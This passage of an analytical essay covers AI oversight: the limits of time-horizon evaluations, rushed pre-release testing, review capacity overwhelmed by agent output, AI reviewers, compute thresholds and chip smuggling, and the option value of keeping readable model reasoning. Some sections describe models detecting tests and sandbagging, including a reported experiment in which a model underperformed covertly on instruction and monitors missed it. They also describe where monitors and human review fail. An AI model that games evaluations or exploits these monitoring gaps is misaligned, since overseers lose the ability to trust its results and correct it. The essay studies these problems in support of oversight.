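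Equal multiples of human time are not always equal steps for a model either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the relationship using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range the relationship is close to the one METR assumes, which gives some support to extrapolating from weeks to months, although there is little data at that end. (Astra's jump in no-CoT capability fell in a similar range, on a different kind of task, and may be less dramatic than it looks.)

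A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives Naam's internal horizons as about 16 and nine minutes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, likewise found that none of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees.

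People can probably keep judging everyday office work for longer than METR's trend would suggest. This is less reassuring for safety testing, because some dangerous things a model might do are more like METR's tasks than like office work. Breaking into a computer system, for example, has a clear test of success.

### Tests that must finish before release

Even with suitable tasks, a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR, although its roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day. The process takes longer because infrastructure breaks, tasks turn out to need fixing, and several people have to check the runs in which the model may have cheated. Faster computers would not shorten that checking much.

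OpenAI released Astra even though UK AISI did not have time to fully test the model's monitorability. OpenAI's system card records that the institute could not complete its agentic tests and that limited testing time restricted the depth of the analysis it did finish. The institute therefore knew less about how well monitors would work when Astra acted as an agent, where a monitoring failure could do the most damage.

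Outside evaluators also depend on what developers tell them. In November METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. METR judged the model substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this. It based its judgement about checkable tasks mainly on one demanding task, a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic researchers. Anthropic could edit METR's draft of the summary before METR approved the final text.

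These observations date from 23 September. METR had access to much more internal information for a broader assessment, which it did not finish until October. Outsiders can evidently still evaluate AI research ability well, but the broader assessment took longer and needed more cooperation from the company.

The length of a testing window is also a business decision. No technical trend forces a developer to release a model before testers have finished, so the shortening of testing windows is easier to reverse than the loss of human baselines.

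### More output than reviewers can read

Once a model is in use, the main difficulty is the number of tasks rather than the length of each one. Suppose a company has 10,000 agents, each taking 200 actions an hour, and a monitor that flags one action in 10,000. That makes two million actions and 200 flags an hour. If each flag takes a person 15 minutes to review, the company needs 50 reviewers who are constantly busy. Covering the whole week would take about 210 people working 40 hours each. Even that is too few, because flags arrive irregularly and a team with no slack can't clear a backlog.

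A flag rate of one in 10,000 is also very low. At one in 1,000, the same company would need 500 people on duty. The easiest way to cut the workload is to make the monitor less sensitive, but it then misses more of what it should flag.

Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes a study in which researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI analyzed public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week from the monitoring of its internal coding agents. By comparison, the imaginary company would generate 33,600 flags a week. Automated stages at Anthropic filter the material before anyone sees it, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap between them is a reason to think that people see only a small part of what a large fleet of agents does.

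Automated monitors can read nearly everything, but their warnings may come too late. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding covers about 99.9 per cent of traffic, and its reviews arrive about 30 minutes after a session. In that time, an agent working at the rate assumed above could take another 100 actions. At both companies, the warning can come after a colleague has reviewed or merged the code. Help Net Security also reports that the researchers could find no publicly named person or team with the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. Someone may hold that power privately, but if nobody does, a faster alarm would not help the company stop an agent much sooner.

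The best evidence of what happens to human review under pressure comes from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts) per engineer using AI. The company reached the goal in ten months, and by the end AI was writing about 90 per cent of pull requests.

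The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

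Human review increased but did not keep up with the volume of pull requests. Combining the shares with the growth in volume suggests that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that nobody looked at rose roughly ninefold.

Yet code quality did not visibly suffer. Developers reversed changes at about the same rate as before, and He and colleagues found no sign that AI-written changes needed more repairs in the following two weeks. This suggests that much of the lost human review had been catching little. However, reversals miss many defects, and they are even less likely to reveal deliberate sabotage, which a capable saboteur would design not to cause an obvious fault.

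The remaining human review may also be less independent than it looks. A coding agent usually submits its own account of what it did and why, and the Oxford and SaferAI researchers think reviewers tend to accept the stated intent. They also expect an agent's blind spots to spread into the tests and documentation that later reviewers use to decide what is normal. They based their analysis on published procedures and didn't measure how often either happens.

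### Models that recognise a test

More reviewers and longer testing windows would not solve evaluation gaming, and how much damage it does depends on the purpose of the test. A model can deliberately fail a capability test, but it usually can't pass one that is beyond its ability unless it exploits a flaw in the scoring. A high score is therefore still good evidence that a model can do something dangerous, but a low score becomes doubtful. In alignment tests, good results become doubtful because a model that would misbehave in real use may behave well when it notices the test. Gaming thus makes reassuring results less reliable in both kinds of test, and clean reasoning is doubtful in the same way.

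OpenAI recently tested whether Astra could underperform covertly when told to. The company's monitors didn't reliably notice when it did, and OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the tests don't show how often it underperforms without being told to. But they do mean that a low score from Astra needs other support, such as results on related tests that would be hard to fake consistently.

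A model can also give a misleading result without scheming. Taylor notes that overseers find undesired traits much harder to detect when the model itself is unaware of them, and that the institute's most difficult examples include models that researchers built to underperform on tests.

Taylor and colleagues' main proposed remedy is to make evaluations so realistic that a model can't distinguish them from real use. This is likely to take increasing effort, because a long agentic task needs convincing files, colleagues and websites, and the model could detect something artificial in any of them.

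Reading a model's reasoning has been one of the better ways to discover evaluation gaming, since the model may write down that it suspects a test. As models need to write out less of their reasoning, evaluators will lose some of that evidence. A lab that plans to rely on pre-release tests when it can no longer read its models' reasoning should expect those tests to become somewhat less reliable too.

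### AI as the reviewer

The main reply to all this is that AI can do the reviewing, which certainly saves labour. In the illustrative company, an AI reviewer that could safely clear 90 per cent of the flags would leave 20 an hour for people to read, enough work for five reviewers. Spot-checking 5 per cent of the cleared flags would add nine an hour. About seven reviewers on duty could then do work that would otherwise need 50.

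Seven people would need a long time to measure the AI reviewer's error rate precisely. Checking 300 randomly chosen flags that it cleared would take them about 33 hours, and if they found no errors, they could be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below 1 per cent. But at a rate of 1 per cent, the reviewer would still clear 43 real problems every day. To be as confident that the rate was below 0.01 per cent, they would need 30,000 checks without an error. At nine an hour, that would take about 139 days, which is longer than METR's latest doubling time. By then the company would probably have replaced the agents, the reviewer or both, and the old checks would be weaker evidence about the new combination.

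Replacing one AI reviewer with several would help only if they made different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss a fifth of problems independently, all three will miss 0.8 per cent of problems. If they always miss the same ones, all three will miss 20 per cent, as a single reviewer would.

Evidence from scientific peer review suggests that AI reviewers resemble one another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers were often useful, and 81.8 per cent of the points that only they raised were correct. But a panel of three AI reviewers matched only 46.3 per cent of a human panel's specific criticisms. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two people. A person and an AI overlapped 5.1 per cent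 of the time, so replacing one person on a human panel with an AI reduced the diversity of criticisms only slightly.

These results favour mixed panels over all-AI panels, but they come from a setting where nobody was trying to deceive the reviewer and the reviewer had no reason to go easy on the author. Neither condition is guaranteed when one model reviews another from the same company, trained on similar data. People therefore still have to check a random sample of what the AI reviewer approves, test the reviewer on problems whose answers they know, and repeat both after each change of model.

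### What people can check for longest

The first parts of human-speed testing and review to fail are timing people on whole tasks and reading every code change, and both are already failing in places. Deciding what to test, and judging whether a test measures it, have held up better. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

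People's lead in designing evaluations could be short. According to Faisal, METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. The suite contains few tasks of this kind, so there is no trend line for estimating when the lead will end. People also remain ahead in the work where it is hardest to prove who is right.

Human checking should last longer where checking a result is much easier than producing it. Someone who could never write a large program may still be able to test it on cases with known answers. These tests can show that the program does what they asked, but they are a poor way to show that it does nothing else.

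Unlike other human review, random sampling doesn't have to grow with the volume of work. Three hundred checks that find no errors support the same upper limit on the error rate whether AI systems produce ten thousand items a week or ten million. However, the number of errors possible within that limit grows with volume, and the time each check takes is growing too. A reviewer who now spends 15 minutes on a flagged action may need days to judge a month of an agent's work. At three days each, 300 such checks would take one person about three and a half years.

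## Judging how long computing power will stay visible

Overseers can usually read a model's reasoning or review its work only if the developer gives them access. Large-scale computing is easier to observe from outside. Sastry and colleagues (2024) were the first to explain why in full, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Frontier training is hard to hide, partly because a large data centre uses so much power. Chips are physical, so a supplier can withhold them much more easily than data, algorithms or finished models. Officials can measure computation and check reports of it. Only a few companies can carry out the main steps in making the chips, so governments know where new ones come from.

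*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that relatively few large data centres still hold most of the world's AI computing power, and that a handful of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips. But a government now learns less from what it sees than it would have in 2024, because models gain more of their capability after training and many chips have reached places where American officials cannot count them.

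### What a compute threshold measures

A compute threshold treats the amount of computation in a training run as a rough sign of what the finished model can do. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic. A common estimate for a language model is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

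The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate their safety and red-team them, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises the law's duties as transparency and incident reporting, with penalties of up to $1 million. A federal executive order also required reports above that threshold, but it lasted only from October 2023 to January 2025.

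The difference between the two thresholds already matters. Rahman cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5, which is well above the European threshold and below the Californian one. SB 53 applies to developers, so another model could still bring OpenAI under the law, but GPT-5 alone would not.

A threshold works only if officials can detect a large run, count its computation (or check the developer's count) and infer something about capability from the total. That inference was always loose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously while a threshold has a sharp cutoff, and that lawmakers have to compromise between what they care about and what they can measure. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A fixed sum buys more computation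 each year, so the cost test would eventually have exempted larger and larger runs.

### The shelf life of a threshold

Algorithmic efficiency is the main reason a fixed threshold goes out of date. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training computation. If a capability now needs R times the threshold, and the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, the capability drops below the threshold after

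t = ln(R) / ln(g)

years. A capability that needs 100 times the threshold gets there in 4.2 years at a 3-fold yearly gain and in 2 years at a 10-fold gain. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. For a capability that now takes 10^27 operations, the results are:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Falls below California's 10^26 | Falls below the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
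| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years |

Most of the uncertainty comes from g. If the capability needed twice as much computation as expected, the threshold would last only about eight months longer at a 3-fold gain, whereas going from one end of Barnett's range to the other changes the estimate by about three years. Anyone using the formula should also check that their value of g describes training. The price of getting a given benchmark score from a finished model has been falling quickly too, but that price also reflects cheaper chips and smaller models, and it is weak evidence of how large a training run must be.

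A regulator can lower the threshold as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples each year, the EU would have to lower its threshold from 10^25 to about 10^23 operations over 4.2 years to keep covering the same capability. The lower threshold would also cover many harmless models, and the regulator would have to look for much smaller training runs.

A run that falls below the legal threshold may still be large enough to find. One proposed international agreement would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them could do about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. A cluster of that size could reach the capability that now needs 10^27 operations in nearly eight years at a 3-fold yearly gain, 3.7 years at a 10-fold gain and about two years at a 60-fold gain. Regulators would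 therefore have between one and three and a half years after the European threshold stops covering the capability to catch it with a lower threshold and registered clusters, and lowering the threshold after that would achieve little.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that researchers need computing power to develop and test new algorithms, so governments may be able to slow efficiency gains by restricting it. If a restriction cut the yearly gain from 10-fold to 3-fold, the EU threshold in the example would last twice as long. Hoping for a cut that large seems optimistic, partly because Barnett expects models that can automate AI research to drive rapid progress just by running, without any large training run.

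### Capability that does not show up in the training total

Developers can also make a model more capable by using more computation at inference time, when the finished model is in use. The model can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that uses more computation at inference. These figures are illustrative, and there seems to be no agreed yearly rate for such gains. But a 100-fold saving in training computation would equal 4.2 years of efficiency progress at the 3-fold rate, and a developer could have it as soon as it was willing to pay for the extra running time.

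Inference gains make training compute a less reliable guide to capability, though the training run is as easy to detect and its compute as easy to count as before. Ansari compared the EU threshold, the former US executive order and Britain's non-statutory code for frontier AI, and found that none imposes any duty on inference. The problem is smaller if dangerous uses need a lot of inference because, as Barnett points out, they might then be possible only on large clusters that officials already monitor.

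Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, complicates the counting of training computation. Much of the smaller model's ability comes from computation that went into the larger one. If the developer counts only the smaller model's training run, the total may be far below the regulatory threshold. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways that capable models can escape regulation.

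Open weights reduce this visibility further, because someone who downloads a model's parameters needs no large training run. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett says a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Someone could therefore modify a model trained with 10^26 operations using fewer than 10^24, well below both thresholds. Regulators could still detect and count the original run, but after the model's release they could no longer use the run's size to tell who has the capability.

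Some critics think thresholds are a mistake, including Hooker, whom Ansari quotes as calling hard-coded ones "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". This objection is persuasive if a government treats the threshold as its measure of danger, but less so if the threshold only decides whose models deserve a closer look, which is the role Ansari would keep for it. A threshold that is easy to apply can miss some cases and still be useful, provided that somebody looks for those cases in another way.

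### Runs and chips that officials cannot find

Distributed training could make large training runs harder to detect. Newer methods let computers in separate places train one model while exchanging much less data, so a developer could in principle avoid building a single conspicuous data centre. Rahman modelled a well-funded developer trying to evade the strictest published proposal for monitoring clusters, and estimated that the hardware would cost about $31 million for a run at the EU threshold and $3.8 billion for one at California's.

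The run would also be inefficient. Rahman estimates that 10^26 operations spread out in this way would produce a model no better than 2.1 × 10^25 operations would in an ordinary, well-planned run. For now, distributed training is a much bigger threat to the lower threshold than to knowledge of the frontier. These results come from a simulator that extrapolates beyond the largest published distributed runs. Rahman describes the extrapolations as generally pessimistic about performance, and since Google and others are still improving the methods, the inefficiency will probably shrink.

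When companies rent chips remotely, the data centre stays visible but its users are hidden. A Chinese company can rent American chips in Malaysia, for example, without importing any. The host government can see the building, and the landlord knows how many chips it has rented out, but neither necessarily knows what the tenant is training. If the tenant rents from several landlords, its total computation is also harder to add up. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that in August a US agency was still mapping how Chinese firms legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, nearly four years after the first major controls on exporting them.

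Smuggling hides the chips themselves, at least from the country that made the rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power. At the rate assumed above, one hundredth of those chips, working together, could pass the EU threshold in about six weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a newer article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China.

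Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Official ownership figures are therefore a poor guide to what Chinese developers can train. By Epoch AI's count of chip owners, which leaves out smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025.

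Smuggled chips leave traces in trade records. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such records can reveal a large flow after the fact, but they don't show where the chips went or what anyone trained on them.

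Chip smuggling reduces what one government knows about another country's developers, which would matter most for verifying an international agreement. A smuggled chip in Shenzhen may still be fully visible to Chinese officials, and smuggling does not hide a training run in Texas from the EU or California.

### Whether the frontier itself will stay visible

Computing power will probably remain useful for monitoring the most advanced developers. Efficiency gains let developers who are behind reach today's capabilities with less computing power, but the leaders can use the same gains and also buy more chips. Epoch AI found in October that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs grow at that rate, the newest models will continue to come from very large data centres, while older capabilities spread to smaller ones.

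The shelf-life formula supports this. If the largest run is 2.5 times bigger each year, each new generation starts further above the threshold, and its capabilities take longer to fall below it. With a 3-fold efficiency gain a year, capabilities that first appear next year would stay above the threshold ten months longer than those that first appear this year. With a 10-fold gain a year, they would stay above it about five months longer.

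Chip sales are an imperfect guide to the size of individual training runs. A company may use new chips to serve customers, run experiments or run more agents. Rahman cites estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, only about a threefold increase between models released more than two years apart. If developers keep finding better uses for their chips than one very large training run, the training compute of frontier models could stay close to the thresholds or even fall below them.

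Treating older capabilities as less important is also a problem, because a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after better models appear. A capability that was dangerous when one company had it will be at least as dangerous three years later, when a thousand groups can train models that have it, unless defences have improved. Visible frontier runs give governments time to prepare those defences but don't remove the need for them.

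### Attempts to keep computing power visible

The largest recent attempt is an American rule on remote access, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in November 2026. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, since 19 November suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo.

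"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The limit is strict in that a customer renting that many would need about a year to reach the EU threshold and more than ten years to reach California's. Linked data centres are counted together, so an operator can't avoid the limit simply by splitting one network among several buildings. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

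The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with headquarters in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports, as are recommendation systems for online shops and social media. The reports and licence applications should give officials a better idea of who is renting chips and where, but they will not show what the chips are training. The main requirement also depends on what the supplier knows about its customer. The rule does not cover downloaded models, and it formally removed an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

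Restricting access to computing power can make it less visible. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) modelled two policies. The first combines strict enforcement on renting and smuggling with an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. It would widen the American lead in computing power from 6-fold to 12-fold in 2027, but by 2030 the lead could be from 5-fold to 17-fold, depending on how well China's own chip production goes. Under the second, Chinese companies would rent through large American cloud providers, and the lead would shrink to between 3-fold and 5-fold by 2030.

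A government would prefer the first policy if it cares mainly about keeping its lead, but it has some reason to prefer the second if it cares mainly about seeing large training runs. This is because American cloud companies can keep records of their customers, and US officials can require them to share those records. US officials have no such way to monitor chips made and used entirely within China. The remote-access rule may therefore improve visibility for a few years but reduce it later, if it leads Chinese developers to rely on domestic chips sooner than they otherwise would.

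Chip location checks deal with smuggling more directly. In one method, a server at a known place sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in mainland China. A chip can delay its answer to seem further away, but it can't answer faster than the signal travels. The check only works if the chip proves its identity with a key that nobody can copy to another machine.

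The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, shows why officials want something better than inspections. Grunewald writes that Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them in an audit in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. A working location check could have settled much of this in a day, but it would not have shown what the chips were being used for. Nor would it recover chips already smuggled. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 alone.

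Inference-time monitoring would cover what location checks and training thresholds both miss. Cloud providers could keep records, identify customers who use a lot of computing power, and look for signs of dangerous use. Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and found that major providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them commercially. But none of the 20 was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove the controls built into a model.

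Monitoring of this kind also intrudes more on ordinary users than counting training runs does, because it involves looking at what they ask a model to do. It works only when people use the model through a provider. Requiring cloud companies to monitor use could cover most uses of a closed model, but it would miss anyone who runs a downloaded open model on their own machines.

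## Deciding whether to give up a tool that cannot be restored

A company that stops building models that reason in text may be unable to get the text back, whereas a government can later lower a compute threshold that it set too high. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) found no confirmed case of a frontier model using latent reasoning, but they think gains in efficiency and capability could tempt developers to switch to it.

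Suppose a lab has a latent-reasoning architecture ready to use. Once it switches, nobody will be able to read its models' reasoning unless a replacement monitor works, and nobody knows yet whether one will. The lab can adopt the architecture now or wait until it knows more. The usual rule is to go ahead if the expected benefits outweigh the expected drawbacks. Economists showed in the 1970s that following this rule leads people to take irreversible steps too often when they will learn more by waiting.

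### Where the idea of option value comes from

*Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods* (Weisbrod, 1964) discussed services such as national parks, hospitals and urban transit. People use some of these rarely and unpredictably, and a closed service may be expensive or impossible to restart. A resident who never uses the local hospital still benefits from having it nearby, a benefit Weisbrod called "option demand". Because the resident pays nothing for this benefit, the hospital may fail to cover its costs even though closing it would be a mistake. Readable reasoning is similar, since a developer may seldom need it but would badly want it after an incident.

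Later economists defined option value more narrowly, as the most a person would pay now to keep something available minus the benefit that person expects from using it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains that this difference arises when people dislike risk and can be negative, so option value is not always a reason to preserve something.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave a reason for caution about irreversible choices that does not depend on disliking risk. In their example, a planner can preserve a piece of land this year and develop it next year, but cannot undo development. If the planner will know more about the land's value by next year, preserving it now has an extra benefit, because the planner can use that knowledge to decide whether to develop it. This benefit, called the quasi-option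 value, is never negative.

Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) reached a similar result in the same year, using the example of a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions more often than they should. Someone who expects to learn more should therefore commit to less today, which economists call the irreversibility effect. Rauchs and Willinger's *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (1996) found strong support for it in experimental subjects' choices, although a company under commercial pressure may behave differently.

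*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) applied the same reasoning to business. In its example, a factory costs $800 and will make one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now has an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, even though the company loses a year's sales. The opportunity to invest resembles a financial option, the right to buy something later at a fixed price, and a company uses up that right when it invests. Pindyck and Avinash Dixit brought this approach, known as real options, to a wide audience in a 1994 book.

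### The lab's choice in numbers

Suppose that adopting the architecture gains the lab 10, in whatever units it uses to compare money, capability and safety. There is a 40 per cent chance that a replacement monitor is shown to work in the next period. Without a proven replacement, the lab loses 15 by adopting. Waiting one period reduces the gain by 3.

| Policy | Monitor works (40%) | No monitor (60%) | Expected value |
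|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 10 | −5 | 1 |
| Wait, adopt only if the monitor works | 7 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Wait, adopt whatever happens | 7 | −8 | −2 |

Adopting now is worth 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1, so a lab following the usual rule would adopt. But a lab that waits can refuse if the monitor fails, which makes waiting worth 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. Waiting is better as long as the delay reduces the gain of 10 by less than 7.5.

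Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes quasi-option value from Dixit and Pindyck's option value. Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to a lab that has already decided to wait. If that lab expected to learn nothing, its best plan would be never to adopt, which is worth 0, so its quasi-option value is 2.8 − 0 = 2.8. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is what the lab gains from being able to wait at all, which is 2.8 − 1 = 1.8. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two are equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in the version of the proof that Fisher published in 2000.

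Confusing the quasi-option value with Dixit and Pindyck's value can lead to the wrong decision. If delay caused a loss of 6 instead of 3, waiting would be worth 1.6, still more than the 1 from adopting now. But Dixit and Pindyck's value would be only 0.6, and a lab that compared it with the 1 would adopt by mistake. The lab should compare the 1 with the quasi-option value of 1.6.

Waiting is also the better choice only if the lab can test the monitor reliably enough. Suppose the test is right only 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the monitor works. The lab will sometimes trust a bad monitor and sometimes reject a good one, and waiting is worth 1.28. If the test is right less than about 76 per cent of the time, adopting now is better. Evaluation gaming therefore affects this decision too, because a model that behaves well under test can make a weak monitor look good.

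### A lab that would adopt anyway

So far the lab has been willing to refuse if the monitor fails. By then, however, it may have promised customers a faster model or watched a rival release one. Let q be the chance that it adopts anyway. Late adoption without a monitor is worth 7 − 15 = −8, so waiting is worth

2.8 − 0.6 × 8 × q = 2.8 − 4.8q

Once q exceeds 0.375, this is less than the 1 from adopting now. Waiting helps only if the lab might act on what it learns, so a lab that is certain to adopt only loses from the delay.

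A lab with a high q can try to lower it instead of rushing. Cutting q from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the value of waiting from 0.4 to 2.32. To get the same increase with q still at 0.5, research would have to raise the monitor's chance of success from 40 to about 57 per cent. Binding the lab to its own decision may well take fewer resources than that research.

A government may see the same choice differently, since people outside the lab would suffer much of the harm from undetected misbehaviour. If it puts the loss at 20, adopting now is worth −2 and letting the lab wait is worth 2.8 − 7.8q. When q is above about 0.36, both values are negative, so the government would do better to forbid the architecture than to accept a promise to wait and see.

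There is little evidence about the size of q. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while acknowledging that it was harder to monitor, and drew heavy scrutiny for it. Davies and Bearman conclude from this that reputational pressure alone may not preserve monitorability. One release is not enough to estimate q, and Astra still writes out its reasoning on hard problems, so OpenAI gave up only part of the tool. The slowdowns in reinforcement learning that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 suggest that bad news sometimes changes what labs do. But with Astra, the clearest public case so far, OpenAI went ahead with the release despite bad news about monitorability. A lab that asks others to assume a q near zero should explain why.

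### When learning does not favour waiting

For a yes-or-no choice like the lab's, the prospect of better information can only strengthen the case for waiting. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that if waiting is best when little information is expected, it is still best when more is expected, because new information cannot help someone who has already committed.

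Choices of degree are less clear. In one of Epstein's examples, a saver will learn more about investment returns before deciding how much to invest. The prospect of better information is a reason to save more now, to have more money to invest well, but also a reason to save less, because each pound saved will do more good. The saver should save more if their relative risk aversion, a standard measure of dislike of risk, is below 1, and less if it is above 1. By analogy, a lab deciding how much recurrent depth to add, while keeping some written reasoning, cannot assume that it should add less because it expects a better monitor. It might reasonably give up more readability this year because it expects that monitor next year.

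Expecting to learn more does favour caution in some choices about how much to do. In another of Epstein's examples, a planner who expects better information paves over less farmland. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied cases such as a potentially toxic substance and found that expected scientific progress justifies cutting its use earlier only under quite restrictive conditions.

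Another assumption is that the news will come whether or not the lab adopts. Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) calls this "independent learning". Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the irreversibility effect can disappear if only an irreversible commitment produces the information, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. A lab could similarly argue that nobody can show that a monitor for latent reasoning works without a latent-reasoning model to test it on. If so, waiting brings no news and is worth 0 in the example, so the lab should adopt now.

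However, the lab could train such a model as an experiment without deploying it. In the example, the experiment would be worthwhile if it cost less than 1.8 on top of the cost of delay. Researchers already test monitoring methods on small latent-reasoning models, although a method that works there may fail on a frontier model. The lab could also be tempted to release the finished model, which would raise q.

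### When waiting is irreversible too

The OECD chapter describes a case in which acting and waiting both have irreversible consequences. Governments cannot recover money they spend on controlling global warming, but they also cannot undo the warming that happens while they wait for better science. Pindyck likewise notes that a company may have to invest at once if a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

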